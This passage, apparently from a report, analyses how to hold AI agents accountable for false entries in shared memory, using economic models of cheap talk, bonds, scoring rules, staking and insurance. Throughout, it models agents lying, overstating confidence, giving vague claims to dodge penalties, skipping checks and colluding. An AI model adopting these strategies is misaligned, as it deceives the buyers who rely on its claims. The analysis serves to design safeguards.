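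| Stale propagation: agents keep using old information after an update | The service processes a new entry before confirming that it is stored | Teammates found new entries in 117 of 120 searches |
| Persisting contradiction: incompatible entries both stay active | A newer entry marks the older one as outdated | Worked in all 90 cases where the service accepted both entries, but in only 98 of 200 cases overall |
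| Lost provenance: nobody can trace an entry to its origin | Each entry names its writer and the entry it came from | The test program rebuilt all 50 four-step chains with the correct writers |

The result for contradictions is the most worrying for anyone who wants to correct a false claim. MemClaw rejects entries that look like duplicates before it looks for contradictions. The filter rejected 206 of the 400 test entries, partly because the researchers' examples were too similar. But real corrections are often similar to what they correct. "S's certificate is invalid" differs from "S's certificate is valid" by two letters, so the filter could reject the correction and leave the false claim in place. Margalit and colleagues suggest looking for contradictions first.

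The test program supplied the link from each entry to the one before, so the perfect provenance score shows that MemClaw preserves such links, not that agents record them correctly. The researchers also tested their own service without comparing it to another, although they reported its flaws.

Scopes can also hinder checking. If the evidence for a claim is in an entry that only the finance team's agents may open, everyone else has to take the claim on trust.

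### Claims that are hard or expensive to check

Several kinds of claim resist checking even with good records.

- **Private observations.** An inspection agent reports that S's warehouse was empty on 3 March. By the time someone doubts this, the warehouse may be full. The agent could sign a photograph, but the signature would not show where or when the agent took it.
- **Forecasts.** Nobody can check "S will deliver by June" before June, and the buyer has to decide earlier. If the agent put the chance at 90% and S is late, that one failure does not show that the forecast was unreasonable.
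- **Judgements.** "S is reliable" combines facts about deliveries and defects with a view about which of them matter most. Readers can check the facts and still disagree about the conclusion.

Other claims can be checked, but only at great expense. An unchecked certificate claim carries an expected loss of $1,000, so a $2,000 visit to the certifier's archive is not worthwhile, even if it would catch every lapse. Costs also add up when ten agents each repeat the same check. They could share one agent's result, but the other nine would then be relying on that agent.

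Checking also has to stop somewhere. The purchasing agent can compare the briefing with the entry and the entry with the register, but if a clerk failed to record the lapse, all three will agree and be wrong. Shapiro points out more generally that no system of stored claims can guarantee that any of them is true.

### Whether only the remainder needs accountability

Supporters of checking can accept these limits and still argue that accountability is necessary only for claims that checking cannot settle. If a $1 search would settle a claim about a certificate, nobody needs to question the research agent, sue its operator or look up its record. People can reserve those more expensive methods for observations, forecasts and judgements.

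This is a good way to set priorities, but more still has to be taken on trust than it first appears. Someone has to save the genuine page, enter accurate data and record what each claim depends on. An agent that leaves out a dependency can do as much harm as one that makes a false claim, because if the information is later withdrawn, the withdrawal will not reach the order that relied on it. Readers also have to use the evidence they get. In most runs of Nakayashiki's procurement test, agents followed an outdated warning that they could have checked.

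Claims that are hard to check may also decide the purchase. If five suppliers all have valid certificates, the manufacturer will choose between them on price, which it can check, and on who seems most reliable, which is harder to check.

Even when a claim can be checked, the wrong party pays for the check. If 200 buyers each spend $1 to discover that the same entry is false, they lose $200 in total. The agent that wrote the entry and its operator lose nothing, and the agent can post another false entry the next day.

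## The case for making false claims cost money

A bond would shift the cost of a false entry to the research agent's operator. Suppose the shared memory accepts a claim about a supplier only if the operator posts a bond. A few random checks might then be enough to make lying unprofitable, so the 200 buyers would no longer each have to search the register. Supporters of bonds start from an old result in economics that messages may convey very little information if they cost nothing to send.

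### What free messages can carry

Economists call communication "cheap talk" if it is free to send, isn't binding and can't be directly verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much information cheap talk can convey when the sender knows more than the receiver and wants a slightly different outcome.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) derives the simplest version in full. In it, the only unknown fact is supplier S's quality, a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The research agent knows the quality, but the purchasing agent must choose an order size on the same scale without knowing it. The purchasing agent aims to match the order to the quality. The research agent's operator earns a commission, so it wants the order to exceed the quality by an amount b, the bias. Each side's loss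 is the square of the difference between the actual order and its preferred order.

Exact reports can't be credible. If the purchasing agent believed them, the research agent would add b to every figure. The purchasing agent would learn to subtract b, and the research agent would then have a reason to add more. Reports that give only a broad category can be credible, because claiming the next category up would exaggerate the figure by more than the research agent wants.

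When b = 0.12, the research agent can credibly say only "below 0.26" or "above 0.26", and the purchasing agent orders the midpoint of the reported range, 0.13 or 0.63. If S's quality is 0.20, the research agent prefers an order of 0.32. That is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so it truthfully reports "below 0.26". If the quality is exactly 0.26, it prefers an order of 0.38, which is halfway between the two orders, so either message serves it equally well.

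The same condition has to hold at every boundary, and it makes each category wider than the one below it by 4b. With N categories, the widths add up to 1:

N × (width of the lowest category) + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

The lowest category must have a positive width, so 2bN(N − 1) has to be less than 1. The largest N that satisfies this is

N = −1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/b), rounded up

| Bias b | Most messages the buyer can tell apart | Buyer's average loss |
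|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

A single message tells the buyer nothing, so at a bias of 0.25 the research agent might as well not write. These are also best cases, since there is always another equilibrium in which the buyer ignores everything it reads. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such categories exist and corrected them. The theorem stands.)

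The biased side is also worse off when its agent can't be believed. At b = 0.12 the operator's average loss is 0.050, but it would be only 0.014 if the research agent could credibly report the exact quality. Such an operator would pay to make its agent believable, and a bond might do that.

People in laboratory experiments reveal more information than the theory predicts, and so did all the language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested in this game. The theory is therefore a better guide to what a sender with a strong incentive could get away with than to how agents usually behave.

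*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models senders who face a cost that rises with the size of the lie. Their messages carry more information than they would if lying had no cost, and they approach the truth as the cost becomes very large. At any finite cost, though, almost every sender still exaggerates, and those with the best news all make the same top claim. Readers aren't fooled on average because they expect the exaggeration and discount it. But an agent that honestly reported a quality of 0.6 would look worse than it should, because its readers would discount that figure too.

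### Fines and bonds

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats crime as a choice. People commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time. They keep the gain whether or not anyone catches them, and with some probability they also pay a fine. A government can deter them by catching more offenders or by raising the fine. Becker favours fines over prison partly because a fine only transfers money, whereas a prison sentence burdens both the prisoner and everyone else.

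A 25% chance of losing $80 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000 are equally bad for an operator that cares only about average losses, since both cost $20 on average. But Becker shows that offenders who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction, while those who dislike it respond more to the size of the fine.

A bond also works against offenders who couldn't pay a fine. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) applied the idea to police officers and auditors who might take bribes. *Corruption Lecture*, a set of teaching slides (Olken, 2017), gives a version in which an officer pays a fee to get the job, earns it back through higher wages, and loses those wages if dismissed for corruption. If the bribe is g and the probability of detection is p, a fee of g(1 − p)/p is just enough to remove the temptation.

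Computer scientists have also tried charging for messages inside a program. In the 1970s and 1980s John Holland designed learning systems made of many if-then rules that communicated through a shared message list. Rules bid for the right to post a message, and each winner paid its bid to the rules whose messages had triggered it. When the program succeeded, the last rules to act received a reward, and over many runs these payments passed the money back to the earlier rules that had made the success possible. Holland called this the bucket brigade. In the late 1990s Eric Baum argued that it had fallen short of expectations because weak property rights let rules make money without contributing anything. In his revised version, trades neither created nor destroyed money, and one rule at a time bought control from the previous owner. Both systems paid for messages that proved useful to the next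 rule, whether or not they were true. A false message lost its value only after losses at the end of the chain had passed back along it.

### How large the bond has to be

Suppose the research agent's operator gains g from a lie, such as a commission for each supplier that the agent clears. It keeps g even if the lie comes to light. With probability p, an adjudicator finds the claim false and the operator loses a bond of size B. On average the lie is worth

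g − p × B

Saying nothing is worth $0 to the agent, so a lie is unprofitable if the bond B is greater than g/p, where g is the gain from the lie and p is the chance of forfeiting the bond. With a gain of $20 and a 25% chance of forfeiture, the bond has to exceed $80. With a 2% chance, it has to exceed $1,000. If the buyer could claw back the commission after a finding against the agent, the formula for bribes would apply and the minimum bond in the first example would fall to $60.

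The probability p is the chance of losing the bond, which can be much lower than the chance of an inspection. Olken describes a field experiment on village road projects in Indonesia that raised the probability of a government audit from 4% to 100%. Missing spending fell from about 28% to 19%. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, which look suspicious but don't prove theft. A shared memory that audited every claim could have the same difficulty if the evidence seldom showed whether a claim was false.

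### What an honest operator pays

Honest agents have to post bonds too. Suppose 5% of an honest agent's claims turn out to be false despite reasonable care, and adjudicators wrongly take the bond on 1% of its true claims. Each bond is locked up for 30 days and could otherwise have earned 5% a year. The table gives the agent's average cost per claim.

| Cost per claim | $80 bond, p = 25% | $1,000 bond, p = 2% |
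|---|---|---|
| Honest errors that come to light | 5% × 25% × $80 = $1.00 | 5% × 2% × $1,000 = $1.00 |
| Wrongful forfeiture | 95% × 1% × $80 = $0.76 | 95% × 1% × $1,000 = $9.50 |
| Lost interest | $0.33 | $4.11 |
| Total | $2.09 | $14.61 |

Honest errors cost the same in both columns because the bond rises in inverse proportion to the chance of detection. Nearly all the extra cost of the larger bond comes from mistaken rulings and idle money. With that bond, wrongful forfeiture alone accounts for about two-thirds of the total cost. An operator that earns $5 per claim could keep making claims with the smaller bond but would stop with the larger one, while a dishonest operator that the bond failed to deter might continue.

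Wrongful forfeiture also weakens deterrence. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, studies networks whose members supply hardware, such as storage or wireless equipment, and lose a deposit if they fail an audit. Honest members sometimes fail too, so what deters cheating is the difference between the two failure rates. If the research agent must post a bond whether it tells the truth or lies, the rule becomes

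B > g / (p − q)

where q is the chance of wrongful forfeiture. At 1%, the $80 bond becomes $83, but the $1,000 bond becomes $2,000 and the honest operator's cost doubles to about $29 per claim. If a lie is no more likely to lose the bond than the truth, no bond is large enough. Qazi expects this to be a serious problem for networks that check computing work, including AI output, by sampling it, because a good imitation can be hard to tell from honest work. In such cases, Qazi would rely more on the threat of losing future income.

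Improving detection is usually a better investment than a larger bond. Raising p from 2% to 25% would save the honest operator in the table about $12.50 per claim. For a certificate, searching the register for a random quarter of claims at $1 a search would cost an average of 25 cents per claim, which the 200 buyers could share instead of each spending $1. The argument for bonds is therefore strongest for claims that are cheap to check but that nobody wants to check every time. Claims about S's reliability or its future deliveries need the largest bonds, and adjudicators are also most likely to make mistakes about them.

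A bond large enough to deter lying may still be too small to deter carelessness. Suppose the research agent can skip the $1 register search and write "valid" for every supplier. If 2% of certificates have lapsed and a quarter of false claims are detected, the operator loses an average of 2% × 25% × B per skipped search, where B is the bond. With an $80 bond that is 40 cents, so the operator saves money by skipping the search. The bond would have to be at least $200 to make the search worthwhile. If only 2% of false claims were detected, it would have to be at least $2,500.

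### Why employers rarely ask for bonds

*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) starts from a model in which a firm should deter theft by requiring a large bond from its workers and spend nothing on watching them. Real firms spend heavily on supervisors and security, and they almost never ask for a bond. Dickens and colleagues consider several explanations, which apply to AI agents to different degrees.

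Workers may not have the cash to post a bond. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this fully explains why firms don't ask for bonds, because firms could at least ask for what workers do have. A shortage of cash could matter more for the operator of an agent that makes many claims. If the agent makes 100 claims a day and each bond is held for 30 days, the operator has 3,000 bonds outstanding, which comes to $240,000 at $80 each and $3 million at $1,000 each. One bond behind all 3,000 claims would be much cheaper but would deter much less, because an operator could lie about 100 suppliers at once, gain $2,000 and lose at most one $80 bond.

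Whoever holds the bond also has a reason to find fault with the worker. Sending the forfeited money to charity doesn't fully solve this, since the holder can still threaten to take the bond unless the worker accepts worse conditions. Qazi points out that software can carry out a forfeiture automatically, which makes the threat of punishment credible. But the software still acts on someone's finding that the claim was false, and that finding can be wrong or corrupt.

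Another obstacle is that courts may refuse to enforce some bonds. According to Dickens and colleagues, courts applying US and English common law won't enforce a contract term that sets damages well above the loss from the breach. Bonds behind claims that are hard to check are the most exposed to this rule, because a low p makes the bond much larger than the harm. For example, a $1,000 bond behind a claim that cost its reader $50 might be unenforceable if the loser challenged it in court.

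Dickens and colleagues suspect that bonds are rare in employment mainly because of fairness and morale. Workers resent an employer that treats them as likely thieves, and may work less hard as a result. If that is the main reason, the rarity of bonds in employment is little evidence of whether they would suit software agents, whose operators are often companies that already pay deposits and guarantees in other business.

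### Vague claims and silence

A flat bond is the same size whatever the agent says and however sure it is, which makes it risky to be specific. The research agent could write "S appears to be in good standing with its certifier", which would encourage the purchasing agent to place the order but be hard for an adjudicator to call false. In Qazi's terms, this misleading sentence is no more likely to fail than an honest one, so a bigger bond would not deter it.

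Penalties often push people towards whatever the auditors don't measure. In the Indonesian experiment, the auditors looked at the books and the road but not at who had got the jobs, and relatives of project heads became more likely to be hired. Qazi also mentions the danger of overcompliance. A large penalty can make it attractive to do something that costs more than honest work but lowers the chance of failing an audit. A research agent might order a second and third search for a claim already settled by one search, or bury a plain answer under qualifications.

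Saying nothing is safer still. Suppose the operator earns $3 for each claim and posts the $80 bond from the table. Making a claim is then profitable only if the agent is at least 90% sure of it. An agent that is 85% sure that S's certificate is valid will say nothing, even though its estimate would have been useful to the purchasing agent. An agent that is 91% sure will write "valid", and so will one that is 99.9% sure, so the reader can't tell how sure the agent was.

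Sceptical readers can partly correct for this. Kartik extends the model of lying costs to senders who can say nothing or give a range at no cost. In the equilibrium Kartik describes, the receiver assumes the worst value that fits the message. If the research agent writes that S delivers "between 60% and 99%" of its orders on time, the purchasing agent acts as if the figure were 60%, so a research agent that knows the true figure is 95% does better by giving it. This reasoning holds only if the reader knows that the agent has the figure. In a shared memory, silence about S's certificate usually means that nobody has checked, and a purchasing agent that assumed the worst would reject most suppliers.

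### Penalties for stated probabilities

Another way to deal with vagueness is to have the agent state a probability and base the penalty on how far off it was. Suppose the agent says there is a probability x that S's certificate is valid. The operator pays K(1 − x)² if the certificate is valid and Kx² if it isn't, where K is the maximum penalty. Weather forecasters call this quadratic penalty the Brier score.

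If the agent actually believes that the probability is r, the penalty it expects is

r × K(1 − x)² + (1 − r) × Kx²

Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives

K × [(x − r)² + r(1 − r)]

The agent's choice of x affects only the first term, which is a square and is smallest when x equals r. The agent therefore expects to pay the least when it states exactly what it believes. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. With K = $100 and a belief of 90%, the agent expects to pay $9 if it says 90%, $10 if it says 100%, and $25 if it says 50%.

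The agent that was 85% sure can now say so, and hedging doesn't protect it. The statement being scored still has to be clear, such as "S holds a valid certificate on 1 June" rather than "S is reliable".

The example also shows how gentle the rule is near the truth. Claiming certainty costs the agent only $1 more than honesty, and a commission can easily outweigh that. Suppose each extra percentage point of stated confidence makes a sale more likely and earns the operator 20 cents on average, so that going from 0 to 100% is worth $20. The operator then does best with

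x = r + 20/(2K)

At K = $100, the agent overstates its confidence by 10 percentage points, which is the same kind of exaggeration Kartik found. If someone checks only a random quarter of claims, K has to be $400 to keep the overstatement at 10 points.

The checks have to be random. If people check claims mainly after something has gone wrong, false claims get more attention than true ones and the rule no longer rewards honesty. Suppose adjudicators examine 25% of claims about lapsed certificates and only 5% of claims about valid ones. An agent that is 90% sure a certificate is valid would then minimise its expected penalty by saying 64%. A system that waits for complaints would therefore train its agents to understate their confidence.

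A scoring rule alone doesn't discourage silence, since an agent that gives no answer pays no penalty. The shared memory could pay a fee for each answer. With K = $100, an honest agent's expected penalty is never more than $25, so a $25 fee would always cover it. But if 98% of certificates are valid, an agent could answer "98%" for every supplier without checking any certificates, lose an average of about $2 per answer, and keep the other $23.

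It would be better to pay the operator for improving on "98%". The payment would be the penalty that "98%" would have incurred minus the penalty the operator's own answer incurs. An agent that repeats 98% would then earn nothing, an honest agent would never expect to lose money by answering, and a $1 register search would pay for itself if K is above about $51 and someone settles every claim.

Market scoring rules extend this to many agents by paying each one for improving on the last forecast. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) builds on a logarithmic version in which agents buy shares that pay $1 if a claim proves true, and the share price is the group's current probability for the claim. Suppose a market of moderate size starts at 50% and the research agent buys enough shares to move it to 90%. The agent gains $59 if the certificate is valid and loses $161 if the certificate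 has lapsed. The summarising agent, which has only read the research agent's entry, has no reason to trade at 90% and earns nothing for agreeing. A sponsor has to fund the market and could lose up to $69 in this example.

Such a market pays agents for accurate conclusions but lets them keep their reasoning private. Brown and McCormick wanted to change that by linking claims to the claims that support or contradict them and rewarding participants who revealed their reasoning. They couldn't find a version that didn't also give people new ways to exploit the market. For now, a buyer who wants the register page as well as the probability has to request it separately.

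### One bond and many readers

The size of a bond is normally set when the agent posts its claim, but the harm depends on how many others use the claim. If one manufacturer relies on the false entry, it loses $50,000. If ten do, they lose $500,000 in total, but the bond is still $80.

The temptation to lie can also grow with the number of buyers. If the operator earns its $20 commission from each of ten buyers before the lie comes to light, the lie is worth $200. If each buyer has an independent 25% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, and a bond of $212 is enough. If all ten rely on the same check, the chance stays at 25% and the bond has to be $800. With 200 buyers, the required bond is between $4,000 and $16,000, depending on how much their checks overlap.

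One remedy is for every buyer that relies on the entry to register that use, and for the operator to add $80 to the bond each time. By the earlier calculation, that costs an honest operator about $2 per buyer, which it could add to its price. But the shared memory has to record every use, and it would miss uses of copies. For example, a buyer that reads only the summarising agent's briefing relies on the research agent's claim without registering anything. Alternatively, the operator could state in advance what its bond covers, such as the first ten orders placed within 30 days, so that later readers would know the bond did not cover them.

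### Deterring a lie and paying for its harm

The $80 bond is large enough to make the lie unprofitable. If the lie happens anyway, the whole bond would cover only 0.16% of the manufacturer's $50,000 loss. The bond needed to deter a lie depends on the liar's gain and the chance of detection, whereas the amount needed to compensate the victim depends on the victim's loss, so the two amounts need not be similar.

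*Reflections on Optimal Punishment* (Friedman, 1981) compares two rules for setting a penalty. The first sets the penalty just high enough to deter. The second sets it so that the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught equals the damage done, and people then commit only offences that are worth more to them than the damage they cause. Friedman shows that both are special cases of a general rule that also counts the cost of punishing. For the false certificate claim, the first rule gives a bond of $80, and the second gives a bond of $200,000, which is the $50,000 damage divided by the 25% chance of being caught.

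The smaller figure makes sense for deliberate lies, because hardly any lie about a certificate is worth more to the liar than it costs the buyer. The larger one better suits decisions about how much care to take. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a lapse that the register misses, and a $300 inspection would catch every such lapse. The inspection is worth doing because it prevents an expected loss of $1,000 (2% of $50,000). But if the operator would lose only its bond, and only after a quarter of these lapses, it won't pay for the inspection unless the bond is at least $60,000.

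Bonds of that size would ruin honest operators. Even a $50,000 bond, enough to repay one manufacturer in full, would cost the honest operator in the earlier table about $1,305 per claim. Of this, $625 would be forfeited for genuine errors and could compensate the people they harmed. The other $680 would be wrongful forfeitures and lost interest. Very few claims about suppliers are worth $1,305 to a buyer, so most of the money for compensation would have to come from someone who can spread the risk over many claims.

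## Who puts up the money: agents, backers and insurers

The data company that runs the research agent could post an $80 bond behind each claim about a supplier, but it could hardly lock up $50,000 behind each one. In several designs, another agent that vouches for the claim, a pool of operators, or an insurer therefore carries part of the risk. Whoever loses money if the entry about supplier S is false has a reason to prevent the error, so the choice of backer matters for accuracy as well as compensation.

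### Posting and challenging a claim

The simplest design, a bonded assertion, has no backer. Everyone treats a claim as true unless somebody puts up money to object. Blockchain developers use this procedure to settle questions that their software cannot answer by itself. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses it to settle how much damage an agent has done, but it works for any statement that an adjudicator can check. For the certificate, it would work as follows.

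1. The research agent posts "the certifier's register shows a valid certificate for S on 1 June", and its operator deposits $80 where it cannot withdraw the money.
2. A challenge window opens, for example for 30 days. If nobody objects, the operator gets its $80 back and the claim counts as accepted.
3. An auditing agent that has found the lapse objects, and its operator deposits a matching $80.
4. An adjudicator whom the rules named in advance looks at the register and decides.
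5. The winner takes back its own deposit and receives the loser's.

The auditing agent's operator gains $80, less $1 for the search. The manufacturer gets nothing unless it made the challenge itself. *STAKESURE* (2024), a proposal for blockchain security, points out that existing systems usually destroy forfeited deposits, and suggests paying them to the victims instead. Users would buy as much cover as they expected to need. That would suit the certificate example because the manufacturer knows its order is worth $50,000, and the research agent does not.

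A claim is accepted if nobody challenges it in time, even if nobody has checked it. If the manufacturer discovers the lapse when the parts arrive in July, the operator will already have the deposit back.

The procedure therefore depends on someone bothering to look. Bindschaedler and colleagues give a formula for when a challenge is worthwhile. If p is the chance that the challenger wins, then

expected gain = p × (claimant's deposit) − (1 − p) × (challenger's deposit) − cost of looking

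If each side deposits $80 and a search costs $1, a challenge is profitable on average when its chance of success is above about 51%. Cutting the challenger's deposit to $20 lowers that threshold to 21%, which encourages honest doubters but also makes nuisance challenges cheaper.

An agent that has already searched the register is almost certain who would win. Paying for the searches that find nothing is harder. If one entry in 80 is false, an agent that searches at random spends $80 for every $80 deposit it wins. When fewer than 1.25% of entries are false, nobody will search for the reward alone, so someone has to pay for random checks.

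In Bindschaedler and colleagues' synthetic tests, uncompensated losses rose about fivefold when claimants inflated their losses and nobody challenged them. When challengers colluded, the system rejected 58% of valid claims. Fees can also make small bonds pointless. The paper's measurements imply that processing a claim costs a few cents at the prices on its test network, but $278 at the prices assumed for a live one, far more than an $80 bond. A company that both sides trust could hold the deposits more simply.

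### Agents that vouch for others

An agent that vouches for another agent's claim puts something of its own at risk. *Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) describes a publishing system for AI research agents in which an agent can stake part of its reputation on a paper. The backer loses reputation in proportion to its stake if the paper is later retracted, and gains reputation in proportion to its stake if enough independent attempts reproduce the result.

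The reproducibility score is the share of attempts that succeeded, with close replications counting more than loose ones. Two successes with weights of 1 and 0.5 and one failure with a weight of 0.5 give 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A paper that nobody has tried to reproduce scores 0.5.

Vouching could help readers tell whether an agent has endorsed a claim or only copied it. If the summarising agent had to stake its standing before its agreement counted, it would have a reason to search the register first.

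But the bonus has to be small compared with the penalty. If 98% of certificates are valid, an agent could vouch for every entry without reading it and collect the bonus 98 times out of 100. Only a penalty more than 49 times the bonus would make this unprofitable, and Dogah doesn't specify either amount. A backer also loses nothing if nobody retracts a false paper, so backers have a reason to resist retractions.

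Traxia also uses backers for the agents themselves. Outsiders cannot check the history of an agent that runs on a company's closed model, so a named researcher has to sign the record of its development and stake reputation on the record's accuracy. Dogah concedes that a dishonest operator and a colluding researcher could still invent the whole record. Parts of Traxia exist as a prototype, but reputation staking is only a proposal. Even if it worked, the researcher's loss of reputation would not compensate the manufacturer for its useless parts.

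### Sharing the stake in a pool

Stakes of real money can shut out small operators. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, design an economy of agents on a public blockchain and calculate how much an agent would have to lock up before taking on a task. Their formula follows the rule for the size of a bond, except that a penalty takes only 33% of the stake:

stake = gain from cheating / (chance of detection × share of the stake forfeited)

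If a dishonest agent could capture the whole value of a $100,000 project and had an 80.5% chance of being caught, deterring it would take a stake of about $376,000. An honest agent gets the stake back, but tying up that money costs $103 a day at 10% a year. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that this could leave the work to well-funded operators. The stake is so large largely because the penalty takes only a third of it. If the penalty took all of it, a stake of about $124,000 would deter equally well, because the agent would stand to lose the same amount.

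The proposed remedy is to let small operators pool their stakes and share any loss in proportion to their contributions. Ten operators would contribute about $37,600 each. But an operator that cheated would bear only a tenth of the penalty, or about $12,400. With an 80.5% chance of detection, its average loss would be about $10,000, compared with a gain of $100,000 from cheating.

Ruan and Zhang also write that the agent at fault bears most of the loss, but this does not follow from their formula. A pool would need a rule to that effect, or members who vetted each other closely, to deter anyone. Ruan and Zhang warn that a careless pool manager could admit poor agents at the other members' expense.

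AgentCity has a separate insurance fund for honest agents that suffer losses. The fund receives 1% of every payment and half of all forfeited stakes, and a human adjudicator must approve each claim. A $10,000 project would add $100, so without forfeited stakes, covering the manufacturer's $50,000 loss would take 500 such projects. These figures come from calculations that Ruan and Zhang plan to test in a later paper.

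### Insurers that post the bond

In *Insured Agents*, Hu and Chen (2026) propose that an insurer post the bond in return for a premium. The agent may also put up a deductible, which the insurer keeps if someone proves that the agent misbehaved.

Hu and Chen doubt that any one system could judge all agents. On a blockchain, any computer can confirm that a participant broke a fixed rule. Agents' tasks are harder to check because they vary widely, involve private data, and often depend on specialist knowledge or on what a person wanted. Hu and Chen therefore call universal verification brittle, and they expect a central verifier to be costly and open to collusion. They would instead divide the work among competing insurers. One might test whether an agent resists manipulation and another whether it keeps to its spending limits. A "master" insurer would rely on these insurers' certificates when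 it posted the final bond.

In exchange for insurance, the agent lets its insurer read its private logs, for example through secure hardware that can prove which software ran. The insurer wants this access because its money is at risk. The agent doesn't have to publish anything.

Suppose the research agent has such a policy and the manufacturer discovers the lapse. The manufacturer files a claim with its evidence and a small bond. The insurer inspects the logs and either pays or refuses. If it refuses, the manufacturer can post a further bond, which the insurer must match, and an independent verifier decides the case. The loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee. An insurer that expects to lose does better by paying the claim at once, so in theory the verifier rarely has to act.

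Hu and Chen support this with a proof, but it assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. It also overstates how readily people would pursue small claims. They find that a wronged user will take the dispute to the verifier if

2 × loss + bond > verifier's fee

This counts the loss twice. Winning restores the loss only once, so even if the winner has to pay the fee, the left side should be the loss plus the bond. With a $60 loss, a $20 bond and a $100 fee, their condition predicts that the user will go ahead, but the user would do better to give up. If the loser reliably pays the fee, as their written rules require, the fee no longer deters a user who expects to win. For a $50,000 order, the correction makes no practical difference.

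The proposal has not been tested in an experiment. Also, the same insurer that reads the evidence has to pay. This is a minor problem when the dispute is about a certificate, because the manufacturer can check the public register. It would be a bigger problem if the dispute depended on what the agent had read in private files.

### Covering what agents say as well as what they do

Two other designs are closer to working software, but they deal with agents' actions and payments. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Agentic Risk Standard, which sorts jobs by what a customer must hand over before seeing the result. A customer who orders a report hands over only the fee, which a vault holds until the work passes an evaluation. For a currency trade, the customer must also give the agent the money to trade with. In that case, an underwriter can charge a premium, demand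 collateral from the agent's side, and repay the customer if the trade goes wrong.

If the manufacturer paid $5 for the research agent's report, it could recover at most $5 under this standard. Hua and colleagues recognise this gap, noting that invented information and defamation do real harm but that there is no agreed way to measure that harm in money.

The researchers released the standard as open-source software and simulated 5,000 transactions. When premiums exactly matched expected losses, customers' losses fell by 61% but the underwriter became insolvent. A 10% surcharge kept it solvent. Doubling the premium cut the share of customers who bought cover from 45% to 13%, and the reduction in losses shrank to 24%. The researchers chose the failure rates and the rules for customers' behaviour, so the simulation illustrates the trade-off but doesn't estimate its size.

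Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, Recourse, covers damage such as an agent deleting too much of a database. Before the agent acts, a contract fixes what it may touch, how to repair any damage, what evidence counts, and how much the deposit will pay. After a failure, the system attempts the repair, then pays for the remaining damage. In one test, it left 2,470 units of harm uncompensated, compared with 5,000 for a system that checked permissions and repaired what it could. Payouts accounted for 1,198 units of that improvement, and the rest came from allowing fewer harmful actions. An ordinary central deposit scheme did equally well, so the blockchain provided neutral custody of the money but did not reduce losses further.

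Either design could cover the certificate claim, but its contract would have to define the loss and make a false statement the trigger for payment, for example when the register shows no valid certificate on the day of the order. Under Recourse's sequence, the manufacturer would first try to return the parts. If S took them back for $35,000, the payout would be $15,000.

The claim period would have to run until the parts arrived, because an evaluator might approve the research agent's report weeks before anyone noticed the lapse. The contract would also have to name the readers it covered, because both designs start with a known customer and Recourse excludes harm that spreads without limit. An entry in a shared memory can reach hundreds of companies. Under Recourse's rules, a record signed by the certifier could settle the dispute quickly, but a log signed only by the operator's software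 would go to arbitration. It would be hard for a contract of this kind to cover a statement like "S is reliable".

| Design | Who loses if the certificate claim is false | What the manufacturer receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonded assertion | The research agent's operator | Nothing, unless it made the challenge | In use on blockchains for other questions |
| Dogah's reputation stake | The agent that vouched | Nothing | Proposed |
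| Ruan and Zhang's stake pool | All members, in proportion to their stakes | Nothing from the pool itself | Designed, with tests planned |
| Hu and Chen's insured agent | The insurer, and the agent up to its deductible | Its loss, up to the limit of cover | Proposed |
| Hua and colleagues' standard | The operator, which loses its fee | The fee | Software released, economics simulated |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues' Recourse | Nobody, because it covers only actions | Nothing | Prototype on a test network |

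### What insurance would cost

Insurance greatly reduces the money that has to be set aside. Suppose the data company has 3,000 claims outstanding, each with $50,000 of cover. Separate bonds would tie up $150 million. At the error rates used earlier, 5% of the claims are false and a quarter of those are discovered, while adjudicators wrongly reject 1% of the true ones. About 66 claims would lead to a payout, totaling $3.3 million. An insurer with $5 million could pay out on 100 claims, and chance alone would almost never produce more than that.

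The premium would still be high, because payouts average $1,100 per claim, compared with a total cost of $1,305 for separate bonds, and the insurer also has to cover its expenses. Cutting both error rates to a tenth would reduce the average payout to about $110. Insurance can let a small operator offer large guarantees without large reserves, but those guarantees will be cheap only if checking improves.

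For the $5 million reserve to be enough, the errors must also be independent. If the register changes its date format and every agent built on one model misreads it, hundreds of claims could fail in the same week. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a deposit ten times the largest single payout against simultaneous failures. It covered eight but was too small for sixteen.

The same danger concerns real insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that dependence on a few model providers could cause many losses at once. It also finds that agents' capabilities are growing faster than their reliability, and that the technology changes too quickly for past losses to be a good guide to prices.

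More than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in conventional policies that weren't designed to cover them, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The data company might have such a policy and not know whether it covers a false entry by an agent. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks, while specialists and start-ups are entering the market. One of the new entrants is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which planned at its launch to combine insurance with audits and a safety standard (Fortune, 2025).

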